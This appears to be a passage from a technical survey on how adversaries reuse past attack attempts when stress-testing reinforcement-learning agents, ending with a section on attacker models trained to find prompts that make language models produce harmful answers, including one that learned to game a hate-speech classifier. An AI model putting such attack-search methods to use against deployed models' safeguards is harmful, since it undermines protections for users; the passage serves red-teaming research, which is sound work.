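Alternating training helped on every task, but it barely brought the reward above zero on the ant. The smoothing penalty alone, without an adversary in training, gave a reward of 2,511 on the ant. Alternating training also took 5 million steps on the first three tasks, compared with 2 million for an ordinary victim.

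The opponent policies of Gleave and colleagues, which beat a humanoid by moving strangely in front of it, also learned from fresh data only. Neither they, nor Zhang and colleagues, nor the *Pong* experimenters trained an adversary with a replay memory and one without against the same victim for the same number of steps. Comparing results across the studies cannot isolate the effect of a replay memory, because the adversaries differed in other ways. The *Pong* adversary could use the victim's gradients and had a goal of its own, the robot adversary had no gradients and minimised reward, and the humanoid opponent could influence its victim only by moving.

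The attack by Zhang and colleagues works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, so a direct comparison would be easy to set up. One adversary could learn with proximal policy optimisation and another with soft actor-critic, using the same frozen victim, perturbation limit and number of steps.

### Attacked transitions in the victim's memory

*Analysis and Improvement of Adversarial Training in DQN Agents With Adversarially-Guided Exploration* (Behzadan and Hsu, 2019) studies a deep Q-network that learns while an adversary falsifies some of its observations. In the paper's model, the adversary attacks each observation with probability p, and every attack changes the victim's action. The victim's memory then contains both clean transitions, which start from a true state, and attacked transitions, which start from a false state.

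Attacked transitions can teach the victim the wrong lesson. Suppose a victim balances a pole on a cart. The pole leans left, but the false observation shows it leaning right, so the victim pushes right and the pole falls. The memory now records that the pole leaned right, the victim pushed right, and the pole fell, even though pushing right is correct when the pole really leans right.

Behzadan and Hsu write the expected temporal-difference error for a state as a mixture of the errors from clean and attacked transitions, weighted by the probability of drawing each kind. They argue that the bias from attacked transitions decreases only if the probability of drawing clean ones rises during training. For uniform sampling and an adversary whose goal is to cause any wrong action, they reduce this to requiring that the probability of drawing a clean transition exceed p. If the clean share of the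 memory is 1 − p, then p must be below 0.5.

The last step of this argument is not rigorous. When the attack rate is constant, the clean share of a full memory stays at 1 − p instead of rising, so the original condition would fail at any attack rate. The limit of 0.5 makes more sense as a rule of thumb that clean examples must outnumber misleading ones.

The rule also depends on uniform sampling, but Behzadan and Hsu list prioritised replay among their experimental settings. Attacked transitions often contradict clean ones, so they are likely to have large errors and high priorities. If attacked transitions make up 30% of the memory and the program draws each of them three times as often as a clean one, they account for 56% of all draws.

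In the experiment, a deep Q-network learned to balance the pole before the attacks began, and it kept training during them. At attack rates of 0.2 and 0.4, its performance recovered quickly. At 0.8 and 1.0, performance briefly peaked, then collapsed about 50,000 steps after the attacks began, and had not recovered by the end of the run. Behzadan and Hsu attribute the peak to clean transitions still in the replay memory. The timing supports this explanation, because the memory holds 50,000 transitions and takes that many steps to overwrite.

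But a high attack rate also hurts the victim directly. The task has only two actions, so every successful attack makes the victim push the wrong way. At a rate of 0.8, this would happen most of the time, however good the victim's memory was. Testing the trained policies without attacks would separate the two effects. The experiment also included no rates between 0.4 and 0.8, so it does not show where the threshold is.

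Zhang and colleagues think earlier attempts to put attacked frames into the memories of Atari agents were not very successful. They think the agents' main weakness was that their neural networks were sensitive to tiny changes in the input, which a smoothing penalty addresses more directly. Recording true states instead of false ones is not an obvious remedy either, because a victim under attack has to learn how to respond to what it sees. Zhang and colleagues' robot victims did worse when trained on the true states than when trained on the false observations they had acted on.

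The remedy that Behzadan and Hsu propose changes how the victim explores. A deep Q-network normally explores by choosing among all actions with equal probability. Under adversarially guided exploration, the probability of an action is instead proportional to

exp([max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)] / ε)

so the actions that look worst are the most likely. The number ε falls during training, which makes the preference stronger. With two actions worth 10 and 9, the worse one has a probability of 73% when ε is 1, and 88% when it is 0.5. The victim therefore practises recovering from the mistakes that an adversary would most like to cause. Its memory records these mistakes together with the true states, so it needs fewer falsified observations.

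Behzadan and Hsu report that training with guided exploration was more stable than training with ordinary exploration and needed fewer samples to converge than adversarial training. They then tested the victim against a learned adversary, itself a deep Q-network with a prioritised memory of 50,000 transitions. The adversary converged after about 90,000 steps against a victim trained with ordinary exploration. It had not converged after 100,000 steps against the victim trained with guided exploration, and it caused smaller losses while using more perturbations. The evidence consists of learning curves on one simple task.

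### Ordinary data in place of attack attempts

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, say that alternating training relies on fresh data because the victim keeps changing. Their method and two others take ordinary transitions and calculate what an adversary could do to the current victim, without storing any attack attempts.

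For attacks on actions, Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, add a second kind of critic to TD3, an off-policy algorithm for continuous actions. The adversary may add a change δ of size at most ε to each action. The ordinary critics and the new one, Q_adv, learn from the same minibatches, but the new critic's target assumes the worst permitted change to the next action a′:

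y = r + γ min Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ)

If the episode has ended, y is r. Suppose r is 1, γ is 0.9, the victim's next action is 0.5, and the adversary can change it to anything between 0.4 and 0.6. If the only candidates are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the critic's estimates for them are 6, 8 and 7, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 6, or 6.4. Without an adversary, it would be 1 + 0.9 × 8, or 8.2.

The stored transition remains valid because the adversary affects only the choice of the next action, which the program recalculates every time it draws the transition from memory. Nie and colleagues prove that, for a fixed victim, repeated exact updates of this kind converge to the victim's value against the best possible adversary.

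The victim trains on a weighted sum of the two kinds of value. When an update that improves normal performance would make the victim less robust, or the reverse, the program removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. Nie and colleagues report better robustness on several control tasks with no loss of normal performance or sample efficiency.

A learned critic can still be wrong. The memory contains few examples of actions that the victim rarely takes, and the minimum in the target favours any action whose value the critic underestimates. The calculated adversary may therefore be exploiting errors in the critic that would not help a real adversary. An adversary that carries out its attacks would discover such errors.

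Nakanishi and colleagues apply a similar idea to observations, using soft actor-critic. They start from a distribution p of plausible noise, such as Gaussian sensor noise, and let the adversary shift it towards harmful readings at a cost. When the cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best adversary chooses a false state ŝ with probability proportional to

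p(ŝ | s) × exp(−Q(s, ŝ) / κ)

Here Q(s, ŝ) is the expected value, in the true state s, of the actions the victim would choose after seeing ŝ, and κ sets how closely the adversary keeps to the original noise. The program approximates this by drawing several false states from p and favouring those with the lowest values.

Suppose three sampled readings would lead the victim to actions worth 5, 4 and 2. The adversary chooses the third reading 84% of the time when κ is 1 and 39% of the time when κ is 10. For the critic's target, the program uses a soft minimum of the three values instead of their plain average, 3.67. The soft minimum is 2.93 when κ is 1 and 3.59 when κ is 10.

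The calculation uses the current victim, so it works on old states without extra interaction with the environment. Nakanishi and colleagues warn that it is biased and noisy if the program draws too few readings or if the best attack is rare under p. In a second version, the adversary uses the worst reading within a fixed limit with some probability, and otherwise a random reading within that limit. They report excellent robustness for both versions in off-policy learning.

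*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) also avoids a long-term memory. Its method, Advis, uses each batch from proximal policy optimisation twice, first to improve the victim's normal performance and then to estimate its performance under attack. Advis calculates how far a permitted false observation could move the average action of the victim's policy. Within that range, it uses the average that makes a stored good action (one with a positive advantage) least likely, or a stored bad action most likely. The importance weight for that step is the action's adjusted probability divided by its original probability.

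Suppose the victim draws its action from a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and a false observation could move the average to anywhere between −0.3 and 0.3. If the stored action is 0.2 and was good, the program uses an average of −0.3, and the weight is 0.66. If the action was bad, the program uses an average of 0.2, and the weight is 1.08. Ten steps like the good one have a combined weight of about 0.015, so a long successful episode contributes almost nothing. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each episode, raise the attack limit gradually during training and use estimators with lower variance.

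They describe their estimators as unbiased or consistent, but the estimates are only a guide to the victim's worst-case return. The assumed average depends on which action the victim happened to take, so the adjusted probabilities may not add up to 1 over all actions, and there may be no single adversary that could produce them.

Advis still did well against learned adversaries on three simulated robots. Its lowest average return was 1,569 on the hopper and 2,155 on the walker, compared with 1,129 and 1,624 for the next best methods. On the half-cheetah it led by 4,111 to 4,028, a small gap compared with the variation between episodes. On the walker, a simple smoothing penalty did better than Advis on average over the worst 3% to 10% of adversaries, so the ranking there depends on how one measures robustness. Without attacks, victims trained with Advis scored lower than most of the others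 on the hopper and the walker.

With similar batch sizes, Advis took about 40% longer to train than ordinary proximal policy optimisation. Alternating training with the adversary of Zhang and colleagues took more than twice as long as the ordinary method.

### How tuning affects comparisons between adversaries

A learned adversary has settings, such as its learning rates, and a poor choice can make a fragile victim look robust. To measure this problem, Andam and colleagues trained victims with six defences and attacked each victim with one type of adversary, using 432 combinations of settings. This type of adversary selects a target action, then uses gradients to find a false observation that makes the victim take it. For each victim, they listed the 5% of combinations (about 22) that did the most damage. These lists overlapped little between victims, so the settings that work best against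 one victim often fail against another.

They therefore evaluated each victim against 2,328 learned adversaries, whereas earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. The settings they list give 776 combinations, each run with three random seeds. Of the adversaries, 1,296 were of the type just described, 600 were of the type that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, and 432 used robust Sarsa.

The most numerous type of adversary was rarely the strongest. It produced the lowest return in only one of the 18 combinations of six defences and three tasks. The type from Zhang and colleagues did so in seven, and robust Sarsa in ten, even though robust Sarsa trained for at most half as many steps as the others. A study that used only one type of adversary would have overestimated the robustness of many of these victims.

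Results for alternating training show how much a defence's measured performance can differ between studies. Without the recurrent network and the smoothing penalty, Zhang and colleagues reported a lowest return of 2,213 on the walker and 2,170 on the half-cheetah, while Andam and colleagues reported 222 and 343. Andam and colleagues used a larger set of adversaries, which may explain part of the difference, but they also trained the victims for fewer steps and used newer versions of the simulated tasks.

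The same problem affects any claim that one replay scheme produces stronger adversaries than another. Suppose 2% of settings produce a strong adversary under either scheme. A researcher who tries 30 random settings has a 45% chance of finding at least one, and a researcher who tries 200 has a 98% chance. The scheme with more tuning would probably look better even though the two are equally good.

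Identical settings would also be unfair. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large errors more often, so the same learning rate leads to larger updates than under uniform replay. A fair test would tune each scheme separately against each victim, with the same number of trials and steps per trial. It would also use several victims, since the better scheme may differ between victims.

Conclusions also depend on how returns are summarized. When Andam and colleagues compared five victims against the same 432 adversaries, only one never failed catastrophically, but neither the mean nor the median return ranked it first. They recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average over the most damaging few percent of adversaries. In a comparison of replay schemes, the lowest return would show how strong an adversary each scheme can produce, and the average would show whether that strength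 depended on one lucky run.

Even this large evaluation provides little evidence about replay, because at least 1,896 of the 2,328 adversaries were trained with proximal policy optimisation, which keeps no old data. The adversaries with replay memories in the *Pong* and pole-balancing experiments were tuned much less. The *Pong* experimenters reused the victims' training settings except for the schedule of random actions, and Behzadan and Hsu list only one set of settings for their adversary. Better-tuned adversaries might be stronger, so the victim trained with guided exploration may be less robust than its test suggests.

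## Whether reusing past attempts widens the states explored

Replaying a transition takes the adversary to no new state, because the program does not run the simulator. State coverage, the range of distinct states that an agent reaches during training, grows only when the agent acts. Reuse can therefore widen coverage only indirectly, and there are three main ways it could do so:

- Replay can preserve a rare success. The adversary keeps training on it, learns to repeat it, and then explores from the states it leads to. The self-imitating agent of Oh and colleagues did this with the key in *Montezuma's Revenge*.
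- An archive can supply starting points. The program returns the simulator to a stored state, and the adversary explores from there without having to learn the way.
- A memory of visited states can identify new ones. The program pays the adversary a bonus for reaching states unlike those in the memory.

Only preserving a success requires training on old transitions. An archive or a novelty bonus also works with an on-policy adversary.

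### A ten-step attack

Suppose an attack needs ten correct pushes in a row, and an adversary acting at random makes each one correctly half the time. A full attempt succeeds once in 1,024 tries. If the program has saved the state after the eighth correct push, only two pushes remain, and an attempt that starts from that state succeeds once in four tries.

The adversary still has to reach the eighth push once, which takes 256 tries on average from the beginning. Saving every advance greatly reduces the number of tries. If each attempt starts from the furthest state so far and ends at the first wrong push, the adversary makes ten wrong pushes on average before it has made ten correct ones, so it needs about 11 attempts. This assumes the program can identify which states are closer to a fall. Otherwise, it must also store and try many states that do not lead to a fall.

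Ordinary replay changes the policy instead of the starting point. Suppose the adversary finds the ten-push attack once and trains on it until it makes each correct push 80% of the time. The attack then succeeds about once in nine tries. If each step is a choice between two pushes, there are 1,024 possible sequences, and before training each occurs once in 1,024 attempts. After training, a sequence that differs from the known attack only in the last two pushes occurs about once in 150 attempts, and one that differs at every push occurs about once in ten million.

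The 176 sequences that share at least seven pushes with the known attack become more likely, and the other 848 become less likely. Replay therefore widens the search near a past success and narrows it elsewhere. This effect can reinforce itself, because the adversary finds its next successes close to the last one and then trains on those too. Sampling rules that favour successes speed up this process. Laux's robot-arm adversary, which often settled on early collisions, may be an example. Attackers of language models can similarly converge on a few prompts.

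### Measures of coverage

The simplest measure of coverage is the number of distinct states visited. In a continuous space almost every state is distinct, so the program has to group similar states into cells, and the count depends on the size of the cells.

The entropy of the visited states also depends on how evenly the adversary divides its time among them. Suppose two adversaries visit the same four cells, so the count of distinct cells is the same for both. One spends a quarter of its time in each cell, which gives an entropy of 1.39 (using natural logarithms). The other spends 97% of its time in one cell and 1% in each of the rest, which gives 0.17.

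Policy entropy measures how unpredictable an agent's actions are in a given state, not how many states the agent visits. An agent that moves left or right at random along a corridor has the highest possible policy entropy but visits only about 16 different positions in 100 steps, because its moves largely cancel out, while an agent that always moves right has zero policy entropy and visits 101. Similarly, if an adversary pushes a walker in random directions, the pushes may cancel and leave the walker in its normal stride. Soft actor-critic's bonus for unpredictable actions rewards policy entropy, so it does not guarantee that an adversary will reach many states.

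An engineer usually cares most about the number of distinct failures. An adversary can visit many states without finding many distinct failures, because the victim may cope well in those states or fall in essentially the same way from 1,000 starting positions. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model of the environment to choose tests for reinforcement-learning agents. Its evaluation compares predictive models by using each one to guide the same search algorithms with the same budget of simulator runs. It counts the failures that are not exact replays of known ones, then the number of different failure behaviours among them, because a small change to a known test may only reproduce the same behaviour.

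### Restarting from an archive

*Go-Explore* (2019) developed restarting into a general method for tasks with rare rewards. Its archive begins with the starting state alone and grows by repeating four steps:

1. The program chooses a cell from the archive.
2. It returns to that cell without taking any random actions.
3. It explores from there at random.
4. It adds every new cell to the archive, together with the route to it, and replaces the route to a known cell if it has found a better one.

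*First return, then explore* (2020) explains the design as a response to two failures of ordinary exploration. An agent can lose track of a promising area it has visited, which the paper calls detachment, and the archive guards against this. Random actions can also prevent the agent from getting back to that area, which the paper calls derailment, so the agent returns without them.

Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) applied Go-Explore to a simulated car in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely series of disturbances that makes a system fail. The adversary receives a large penalty if an episode ends without a failure, and a smaller penalty at each step that is larger for more unusual disturbances. A good driving system fails only after unusual events, so the smaller penalties can steer the adversary away from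 failures.

In the test, the car approaches a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour while a pedestrian crosses. At each step, the adversary sets the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. Koren and Kochenderfer compared Go-Explore with proximal policy optimisation and with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible actions and explores the promising branches most. Each method ran for 100 iterations with a batch size of 500. In the easy scenario, the adversary's final penalty was also smaller if the pedestrian ended up closer to the car.

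| Scenario | Steps | Guidance from distance | Policy optimisation | Tree search | Go-Explore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | Yes | Found the likeliest failure | Found a failure | Found the least likely failure |
| Medium | 50 | No | No failure | Found a likelier failure than Go-Explore | Found a failure |
| Hard | 100 | No | No failure | No failure | Found a failure |

The medium and hard scenarios cover the same five seconds of traffic, but the hard one divides them into twice as many steps. Go-Explore was the only method that still found a failure in the hard scenario. But it did worst when the reward gave useful guidance, so restarting from earlier states seems to help mainly when failures are hard to find by chance.

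The experiment compares whole algorithms on one traffic situation, without reporting how much the results vary between repeated runs. It scores each method by its most likely failure, not by how many different failures it found. The archive does not give a count of different failures, or even of distinct states, because the program identifies a cell by the step number and a rounded version of the adversary's latest action. This avoids needing access to the simulator's internal state, but it means two attempts can share a cell even if the pedestrian is in different places, and the archive keeps only one of them.

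The program returns to a cell by repeating the actions that led to it, which works reliably only if the simulator and victim respond the same way each time. If the victim in the ten-push example repeats its earlier response 90% of the time at each step, the program gets back to the eighth push in only 43% of attempts, and the chance of success falls from one in four to about one in nine. Saving the complete state of the simulator avoids this problem, but this isn't possible with a physical robot.

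After each search, Koren and Kochenderfer refined the failures by training a policy from the last step of the failure, then from progressively earlier steps. This produced more likely failures for every method that had found one, although it used batches ten times as large as those in the original search. The refinement is designed to explore states near a known failure, whereas the archive search explores more widely.

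### Rewards for reaching new states

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, tested memories that measure novelty. Their adversaries falsify observations or control an opponent, and they learn by proximal policy optimisation. Besides the reward for defeating the victim, an adversary can receive one of four bonuses. Two of these are designed to increase coverage:

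- The state-coverage bonus compares each new state with the states in the latest batch.
- The policy-coverage bonus compares it with all the states since training began.

For both bonuses, the program measures the distance from the new state to its K-th nearest neighbour in the memory, for a fixed K. The bonus grows with the logarithm of this distance, so a state at a distance of 2 earns about 3 more than one at a distance of 0.1. If the adversary tips a walker to the left in one batch and to the right in the next, falling left would look new again if the memory held only the latest batch instead of all of them. The program uses the old states only to calculate the bonus and does not train the policy on old transitions.

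The table gives the victims' average scores, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The adversary without a bonus is the one from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, retrained with a simple reward for stopping the victim from completing its task. The first row covers nine tasks in which the victim is rewarded only for reaching a goal. Each of the other rows is an average over six victims, or four for the ant, and most of these victims were trained to resist attacks.

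| Task | No attack | No bonus | Latest batch | Full memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine goal tasks | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| Hopper | 3,346 | 1,306 | 1,345 | 1,149 |
| Walker | 4,224 | 2,850 | 2,853 | 2,513 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,513 | 2,462 | 2,433 | 2,427 |
| Ant | 5,058 | 1,544 | 1,672 | 1,520 |

The full memory produced the strongest attack in every row, but its lead on the half-cheetah and the ant was small. Its lead on the nine goal tasks came from just one, in which a humanoid has to stand up. In that task, the victim scored 0.99 against the adversary with the short memory and 0.23 against the one with the full memory. On the other eight tasks, the short memory did slightly better on average. A longer memory of visited states therefore seems to help only in some tasks.

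The best bonus sometimes used no memory. In the goal version of the walker task, the strongest attack used a bonus for drawing the victim towards its own starting state. This attack cut the victim's score from 0.95 to −0.04 within 500,000 steps. Without a bonus, the adversary reduced the score only to 0.85 in 5 million steps.

A novelty bonus can also distract the adversary from attacking. Zheng and colleagues therefore reduce the bonus's weight when the attacks become less effective. In four of the nine goal tasks, this improved on the best result achieved without the adjustment.

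They also tested the humanoid blocking game of Gleave and colleagues. With the full-memory bonus and the adjustable weight, the adversary won 83.91% of episodes, compared with 59.64% for the original method. The original study reported 86%, so the rates are comparable only within a study. The new adversary stayed on its feet and intercepted the runner instead of collapsing, which is evidence that it used a different kind of attack as well as winning more often.

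The win rate also depended on whose states the novelty bonus counted. It fell to about 60% when the bonus counted only the adversary's own states, but remained high when it counted only the victim's. An adversary can apparently try many new postures without exposing any new weakness in its victim.

Zheng and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider coverage of the two players' states, but they report scores and win rates, not the number or entropy of the states visited. They also did not test the short memory in this game, so the result does not show how much the full history contributed.

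### Replaying difficult environments

A memory can also counteract narrowing that the adversary itself causes. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) studied adversaries that design mazes and race tracks for a victim to train on. In the basic method, PAIRED, the adversary's reward is an estimate of the victim's regret, calculated as the return of a second trained agent, the antagonist, minus the victim's return. If the antagonist scores 0.9 in a maze and the victim scores 0.2, the adversary gets a reward of 0.7. It gets no reward for a maze that neither can solve, which discourages it from building impossible ones.

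On race tracks, PAIRED's adversary learned to exploit differences between the two agents and drifted towards simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The victim became a poor driver even on easy tracks. Jiang and colleagues then gave each agent a memory of the tracks with the highest estimated regret. The agents drove on new tracks just to estimate regret, and updated their policies only on tracks from the memory. The tracks regained much of their lost complexity. On 20 copies of Formula One circuits, these victims drove significantly better than victims trained with PAIRED alone, but worse than victims trained on random tracks.

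The most successful method used no learned adversary. It generated tracks at random, stored those with the highest estimated regret, and trained the victim only on the stored ones. With replay in half of the episodes, it made half as many updates as a version that also trained on the new tracks, but it performed better. In the maze experiments, with ten runs per method, victims trained with random generation and replay needed well under 250 million steps to outperform victims trained with PAIRED for 3 billion.

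In this method, the random generator produced the variety, and the memory selected from the environments it generated. Jiang and colleagues point out that replay depends completely on the quality of those environments. They suspect that random generation may fail to produce useful ones when there are many more features to vary.

Their measurements, the number of blocks in each maze and the length of the shortest path to the goal, also concern complexity more than coverage. With a learned adversary, replay made the mazes more complex early in training, but PAIRED without replay later produced more complex ones. A set of mazes can have long paths and still be very similar, so these numbers do not measure how many different situations the victim faced. The victims' better performance on unfamiliar mazes and circuits is indirect evidence of useful variety.

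### Finding the same failures faster

Two studies of testing efficiency use past data to find failures much sooner. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested fully trained agents that rarely fail. After about 300,000 training episodes, a typical simulated humanoid, whose task was to stand without falling, fell once in 110,000 episodes. The final agent therefore fails too rarely for an adversary to learn from it which starting positions are dangerous.

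Earlier versions of the agent fell more often, so Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network on those versions' successes and failures. The network predicts the probability of failure from the starting position and the stage of training. The stage of training labels the agent's version, like the time labels of Foerster and colleagues. To attack the final agent, the program draws many starting positions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats this with new draws until the agent fails.

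Uesato and colleagues compared the predictor with random testing and with a simpler use of memory, which restarts the agent from every position that caused a failure in training, most recent first. Across five humanoid agents, the median number of episodes needed to find a failure was 33 with the predictor, about 10,000 with the stored positions and about 110,000 with random testing. For one of the five agents, none of the stored positions caused another failure.

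The stored failures were even less useful in a driving simulator, where the starting condition is the shape of the track. Fewer than 20 of the stored tracks belonged to the test distribution, and none caused a crash again. The agents had learned to handle those tracks, though they still failed on others. By generalising from past failures, the predictor could recognise risky tracks that were not in the memory, and it found a crash after a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

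The predictor finds new starting positions, but nothing makes it favour new kinds of failure. It relies on the final agent failing in ways related to earlier agents' failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is insufficient if the failures are unrelated. For example, a humanoid that used to fall backwards might learn a new stance that makes it fall sideways from previously safe positions, and the predictor would still rate those positions as safe.

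Uesato and colleagues argue that the method covers all kinds of failure, but their evidence does not rule out that it misses a common one. They also used the predictor to estimate how often an agent fails, testing risky positions more often and giving each failure a smaller importance weight to compensate. On the humanoid, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They argue that the estimates would vary widely if the predictor neglected some failures. But an estimate could miss a kind that accounts for half of all failures and still be within a factor of three.

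In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) select individual states from past driving instead of starting positions. Their adversary controls the traffic around an automated car. Most driving states contain no information about crashes, so the program estimates the danger of each state and discards those that are not critical. It then links the remaining states as if they had followed one another directly, so that the reward for a crash passes back to the earlier critical states.

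In one experiment, the adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles and received a reward of 20 for each crash. A filter removed 80.5% of episodes entirely and 99.3% of all time steps. An adversary trained by proximal policy optimisation on the remaining steps learned to cause more crashes, but one trained on all the data made no progress. The remaining data included near misses from episodes without a crash, so the adversary also learned from failed attempts. Both adversaries used the same training method, so the experiment shows the value of selecting data rather than keeping it for a long time.

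Feng and colleagues then trained traffic and used it to estimate how often the car crashes. On a two-lane highway, they needed an average of 91,000 tests to reach a given precision, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulated traffic. The method is meant to reproduce the normal mix of crashes, and after importance weighting, the rates of sideswipe, rear-end, angle and head-on crashes agreed with those in ordinary traffic to within the precision of the test.

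This agreement provides only limited evidence about rare kinds of crash. At the reported rate, the 234 million episodes of ordinary traffic contained only about 37 crashes, while the 3.15 million episodes with trained traffic contained about 10,000. A kind of crash that makes up 1% of the total would probably not appear among the 37. The trained traffic may have caused some crashes of that kind, but comparing four broad types could not reveal them.

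The same study provides evidence that an adversary can narrow its search by learning from its own successes. When the adversary trained on data from its current policy, the crash rate during training rose, but its final estimate of the car's normal crash rate was too low. Feng and colleagues show that the best policy for collecting data should do almost the opposite of the policy being learned, choosing more often the manoeuvres that the learned policy rarely chooses. An adversary that collects its own data instead concentrates on the crashes it can already cause. They avoided this problem by collecting data with a separate policy that stayed fixed throughout training.

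### Searching near known failures and elsewhere

Recent testing methods search both areas where the victim has failed and areas they have not yet examined. *FATE-VLA* (2026), which tests robots that act on images and instructions, keeps one archive of all the scenes it has run and another of those in which the robot failed. Once it has examples of both success and failure, it generates new scenes near the known failures, using a machine-learning model to guide the choice. It also tries to keep the full set of scenes diverse.

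*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) argues for spreading tests evenly when the location of failures is unknown. Its method tests the most difficult tasks first and falls back on broad exploration if these reveal no failures. It builds on adaptive random testing, which assumes that failing cases lie close together in continuous regions. If so, a test near a known failure will probably find another failure in the same region, but other failure regions may be far away.

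Suppose a second failing region covers 5% of all possible scenes, and an engineer can run 100 tests. If all 100 are close to a known failure elsewhere, none will reach the second region. If the engineer places 20 of them at random, the chance that at least one reaches it is 64%, and 80 tests remain for examining the known failure.

The proportion of tests that fail is therefore a poor measure of how thorough a search has been. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) illustrates this with models that predict failures and learn from new test results. It compared two versions, IRTest-R and IRTest-L, with random testing in three environments, using a budget of 150,000 cases. At a fixed prediction threshold, IRTest-R had a higher failure rate than IRTest-L. Its models had learned from successive datasets containing more and more failures.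 With the thresholds instead adjusted so that each method identified half of all failing cases, IRTest-L had the highest failure rate.

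## Experiments with attackers trained against language models

Red-teaming is the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. When the victim is a language model, the adversary is usually another language model, called the attacker. The attacker writes a prompt, the victim answers it, and a classifier, often a third language model, scores how harmful the answer is from 0 to 1. The attacker's reward depends on this score. An attack attempt is usually a single prompt, which the attacker writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the attacker receives the reward only after the classifier has scored the answer.

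The victim model is frozen in the training experiments below, so the scores stored for past attacks stay valid, apart from random variation in its answers. Most of these attackers need only the text of its answers, not its weights.

A stored score is only as reliable as the classifier that produced it. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried a hate-speech classifier on a victim trained to refuse harmful requests. In four examples where the victim refused, this classifier gave scores between 0.72 and 0.96, while a classifier designed for safety testing gave 0.02 or less. The attacker had learned to write prompts that got high scores from the hate-speech classifier even when the victim refused. A replay memory would make this worse, because it would keep such prompts as its most valuable entries.

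### Why attackers repeat themselves

Suppose one prompt scores 0.95 and a very different one scores 0.90. If the attacker writes the first with probability p and the second otherwise, its average score is 0.90 + 0.05p, which is highest when p is 1. An attacker that maximises reward therefore stops writing the second prompt, even though that prompt may reveal a separate fault. This convergence on a few near-identical attacks is called mode collapse.

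Lee and colleagues trained an attacker against Google's Gemma-2b-it using REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. About 98% of the attacker's prompts succeeded, but they were almost identical. When tested on ten other models, the prompts worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine.

The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original language model. With this penalty, the best possible attacker still writes a variety of prompts. According to Bartoldson, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony*, it writes each prompt y with probability proportional to

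π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref is the original model, r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty. But the REINFORCE attacker had such a penalty and collapsed anyway. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute the problem to the way on-policy methods approach this target. Once an on-policy attacker stops writing one kind of prompt, it gets no more evidence that the kind works. A memory of old prompts would supply that evidence, but these methods assume fresh data.

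### Trajectory balance

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each object with a probability proportional to its reward. If there were only three possible prompts, with rewards of 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would generate them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, while a reward-maximising attacker would generate only the first.

The attackers in this section learn this behaviour by minimising the trajectory-balance loss, or a variant of it:

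(log Z + log π(y) − log R(y))²

Here π(y) is the probability that the attacker writes prompt y, R(y) is the prompt's reward, and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. The loss is zero for every prompt only if π(y) = R(y) / Z, which is the desired behaviour. Computing Z exactly is infeasible, so the program learns it along with the policy or estimates it from each batch.

This loss can use stored prompts without the importance weights that a policy gradient needs, because its condition applies to each prompt separately, regardless of which attacker wrote it. Suppose the current attacker writes the second of the three prompts 5% of the time. The expression in brackets is then log 10 + log 0.05 − log 3, or −1.79, so reducing the loss raises the prompt's probability. When the probability reaches 30%, the loss is zero, and replaying the prompt has no further effect.

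This makes it safer to reuse successes heavily with trajectory balance than with self-imitation. It also means that drawing some entries more often than others does not change the ideal solution, as long as every possible prompt has some chance of being drawn. In practice, a network cannot satisfy the condition for every prompt at once, so the sampling rule still determines which prompts it fits best.

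Trajectory balance does not correct a misleading score, however. If a prompt works one time in five and the memory records only the success, the loss trains the attacker towards the inflated reward. Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by sampling five answers to each prompt and averaging the logarithms of their scores, which gives unreliable attacks a very low reward. If one answer scores 0.9 and four score 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.19, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a score of 0.025.

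### A replay buffer and a second stage of imitation

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, credit Lee and colleagues with the first use of GFlowNets for red-teaming. The attacker of Lee and colleagues was mostly GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, which first learned to imitate 3,003 harmful prompts from public datasets. Its reward has two factors, one for the harmfulness of the victim's answers and one for how natural the prompt is:

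R(y) = score(y)^10 × π_ref(y)

Raising the score to the tenth power greatly magnifies differences between scores. A prompt that scores 0.8 receives 1,024 times the harmfulness reward of one that scores 0.4.

For each item in a training batch, the program either writes a new prompt or draws one from the replay buffer, with equal probability. It can write some of the new prompts with extra randomness because the loss works with prompts from any source, and it does so. Each buffer entry holds the prompt and the logarithms of both factors, so replaying it requires no new answers from the victim. Training ran for 5,000 steps of 128 prompts each, or 640,000 in all. About half of these were new, and scoring them took about 1.6 million answers. Without the buffer, the same number of training examples would have required 3.2 million.

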